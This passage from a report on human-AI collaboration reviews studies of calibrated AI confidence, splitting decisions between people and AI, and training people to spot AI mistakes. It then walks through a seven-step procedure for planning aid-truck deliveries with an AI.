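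A probability for the whole answer is easier to use if it is *calibrated*, meaning that about 80% of the statements the AI rates at 80% turn out to be true. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) had people judge statements based on Wikipedia. Participants had a link to a web search and were paid for accuracy. GPT-4o supplied the probabilities, which the researchers calibrated using statements with known answers. Showing people these probabilities raised their accuracy from 68.9% to 72.3%. Showing only three levels, equivalent to "likely false", "uncertain" and "likely true", gave similar accuracy (72.5%), so a simple label may be enough.

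Yet GPT-4o alone would have scored 73.3%. People lost accuracy by overruling it when it was confident, mostly because, by the researchers' estimate, they overrated their own evidence rather than because they distrusted the AI. Participants were wrong 16% of the time when they were certain a statement was true, and 29% of the time when they were certain it was false. Correcting this overconfidence would have added 1.7 percentage points to their accuracy, while correcting their distrust would have added only 0.1.

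Stating the AI's confidence also has a drawback, because people put in less effort when that confidence is high. Participants spent about 40% less time on statements the AI rated as certainly true than on those it rated at 50%. The reduced effort did little harm here, but it could do more where the AI's confidence is poorly calibrated. This is a risk in planning, because planners rarely have thousands of past plans with known results to calibrate it against.

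### Handing over some cases and hiding advice on others

Since people did worse than the AI when it was confident and better when it was unsure, Agarwal and colleagues tried dividing the statements between them. Let $x$ be the AI's probability that a statement is true, and $V(x)$ the accuracy of people who have seen that probability. The AI should decide alone when

$$\max(x, 1-x) > V(x).$$

The left side is the AI's accuracy if it picks the likelier answer. At $x = 0.5$ it is only 50%, whereas people scored 62%, so people should decide. For these participants, the AI did better whenever $x$ was below 0.33 or above 0.69. The researchers estimated $V$ in one experiment and then tested five arrangements on new participants:

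| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide everything without AI | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three levels | 72.5% |
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest without its probability | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest and see its probability | 74.9% |

Dividing the statements between people and the AI worked better than giving people advice on all of them. It also beat the AI alone by 1.6 points, so the people contributed something. But once the AI had handled the statements it was confident about, showing people its probabilities for the rest added only 0.2 points, which could be chance. The benefit of dividing the statements fits the pooled finding that experiments with some division of labour showed more synergy.

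Uncertain advice can make a person's judgement worse. Krass (2025), in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, interviewed Moehring about an earlier experiment with more than 225 radiologists. The AI was more accurate than about three quarters of them, yet on average its predictions didn't improve their readings of X-rays. Confident predictions helped, especially those that found nothing wrong, but uncertain ones made the radiologists less accurate than they were with no prediction.

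A hospital in that position could hide the AI's prediction whenever it is unsure. The radiologists' paper, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), went further. It concluded that unless somebody can correct radiologists' mistakes in using the AI, each case should usually go to either a person or the AI, rather than to a person with AI help. Moehring also suggests training AI tools to concentrate on what people overlook, which would reduce the overlap between people and the AI.

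These rules depend on data about how accurate people and AI are on each kind of case. Without such data, one option is a fixed rule that turns a person's and an AI's calibrated probabilities into a yes or no. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) implies that such a rule can be guaranteed never to do worse than the less accurate of the two only if it follows the same one essentially every time. Collaboration becomes possible when more is known than that one of them is very confident, for example that one can reliably spot the other's obvious mistakes.

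Better models leave less for people to do. In the August 2026 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how the arrangements would perform with GPT-5.6 Sol and web search:

| Arrangement | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 86.4% |
| People decide everything and see its probability | 83.0% |
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest and see its probability | 86.7% |

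People would check 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and would barely improve the result. These estimates assume that people would respond to the new model's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's. If that assumption is roughly right, paying people to check such statements at all is hard to justify.

Planning differs from this task, in which every statement was complete and a model with web search could look up the evidence. An AI can be rightly confident that it has solved the truck problem as described, but its confidence is not evidence about the size of North's store. For planning, it makes more sense to divide each problem between people and the AI than to assign whole problems to one or the other. *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) similarly argues that the AI's role should depend on the type of task and on whether people or the AI are better at it.

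### Training people to spot the AI's mistakes

One can also teach people where the AI tends to fail, instead of controlling what they see. MIT News' *Automated system teaches users when to collaborate with an AI assistant* describes a system by Mozannar and colleagues that finds kinds of cases where people trust the AI too much or too little. A language model turns each kind into a rule, such as "ignore the AI on pictures of motorways at night". People then practise on examples and see the right answer and how often they and the AI get such cases right.

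The training raised accuracy by about 5% when people looked for traffic lights in blurry photographs, and it didn't slow them down. It was less effective when people answered multiple-choice questions with ChatGPT, possibly because ChatGPT's explanations already gave them some idea of when to trust it.

Another group got recommendations about when to trust the AI but no training, and became slower and less accurate. Mozannar thinks the recommendations confused people, and that people dislike being told what to do. Labelling advice "ignore this advice" may therefore work less well than not showing it.

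Training needs many past cases with known answers, and it goes out of date when the model changes. For example, a rule about motorways at night could make people reject good advice from next year's model. Kong and colleagues' finding that the best level of trust depends on the AI and the task also suggests that training for one model may not suit another.

### From a first goal to an accepted plan

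Carnegie Mellon University's *Framework Grounded in Collective Intelligence Aims to Create Effective Collaboration* summarises a proposal for designing teams of people and AI. The proposal starts with goals and constraints, then moves to dividing up roles, directing attention and questioning, and training and evaluation. The procedure below follows a similar order for the aid coordinator, who has a morning to plan deliveries with ten trucks. Each truck can carry 1,000 meals to North or 600 to South.

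| Step | In the truck problem | Rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the goal alone | The coordinator writes down the goal, the known limits and a rough plan of six trucks North and four South | Experiments, with mixed results |
| 2. Fill the gaps | The AI asks how much each camp can store. The coordinator doesn't know, phones North and learns that the limit is 5,000 meals | Experiments for the questions, argument for the phone call |
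| 3. Settle the trade-off | The AI makes the case for sending more to each camp. The coordinator requires at least 2,400 meals for each | Argument; experiments on two-sided arguments are mixed |
| 4. Check the formal model | The AI puts the model back into ordinary words, and the coordinator names a plan it must reject | Tests of software, and argument |
| 5. Solve and verify | A solver finds the best plan, and a separate program checks it against the limits | Tests of software |
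| 6. Look for assumptions | The coordinator asks what each part of the plan takes for granted | One inconclusive experiment, and argument |
| 7. Accept or reject | The coordinator compares the result with the rough plan and records the reasons for the decision | Argument |

Researchers tested these steps separately, and often on questions with known answers, so the case for combining them is itself an argument.

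The rough plan in step 1 takes a few minutes and gives the coordinator something to compare with the AI's. If the trucks have to leave in ten minutes, the coordinator should probably skip it and start with the AI, but the phone call in step 2 is still worth making.

In step 3, the AI can calculate that each truck sent South instead of North delivers 400 fewer meals. The coordinator should decide whether South's need justifies that loss. Asking the AI for both sides guards against an adviser with its own preference, like the agent in the farming experiment, although that experiment didn't test this remedy.

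The rough plan is useful again in step 4 because it breaks North's storage limit, so the formal model should reject it. If the model accepts it, the formaliser has left out that limit. The coordinator doesn't need to take part in step 5, in which the solver again assigns five trucks to each camp.

At step 6, the coordinator may have to return to an earlier step. The plan depends on all ten trucks running, so the coordinator checks with the garage and learns that one is being repaired. With nine trucks, the solver assigns five to North and four to South, which delivers 7,400 meals and still gives South its 2,400. If a delivery this large warrants a second opinion, a colleague should first think about the problem without seeing this plan.

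The coordinator accepts the plan, noting the storage limit, the missing truck and the reason for South's minimum. After the delivery, the camps report how many meals arrived and how many they could store. Any difference from the plan goes into the next specification.
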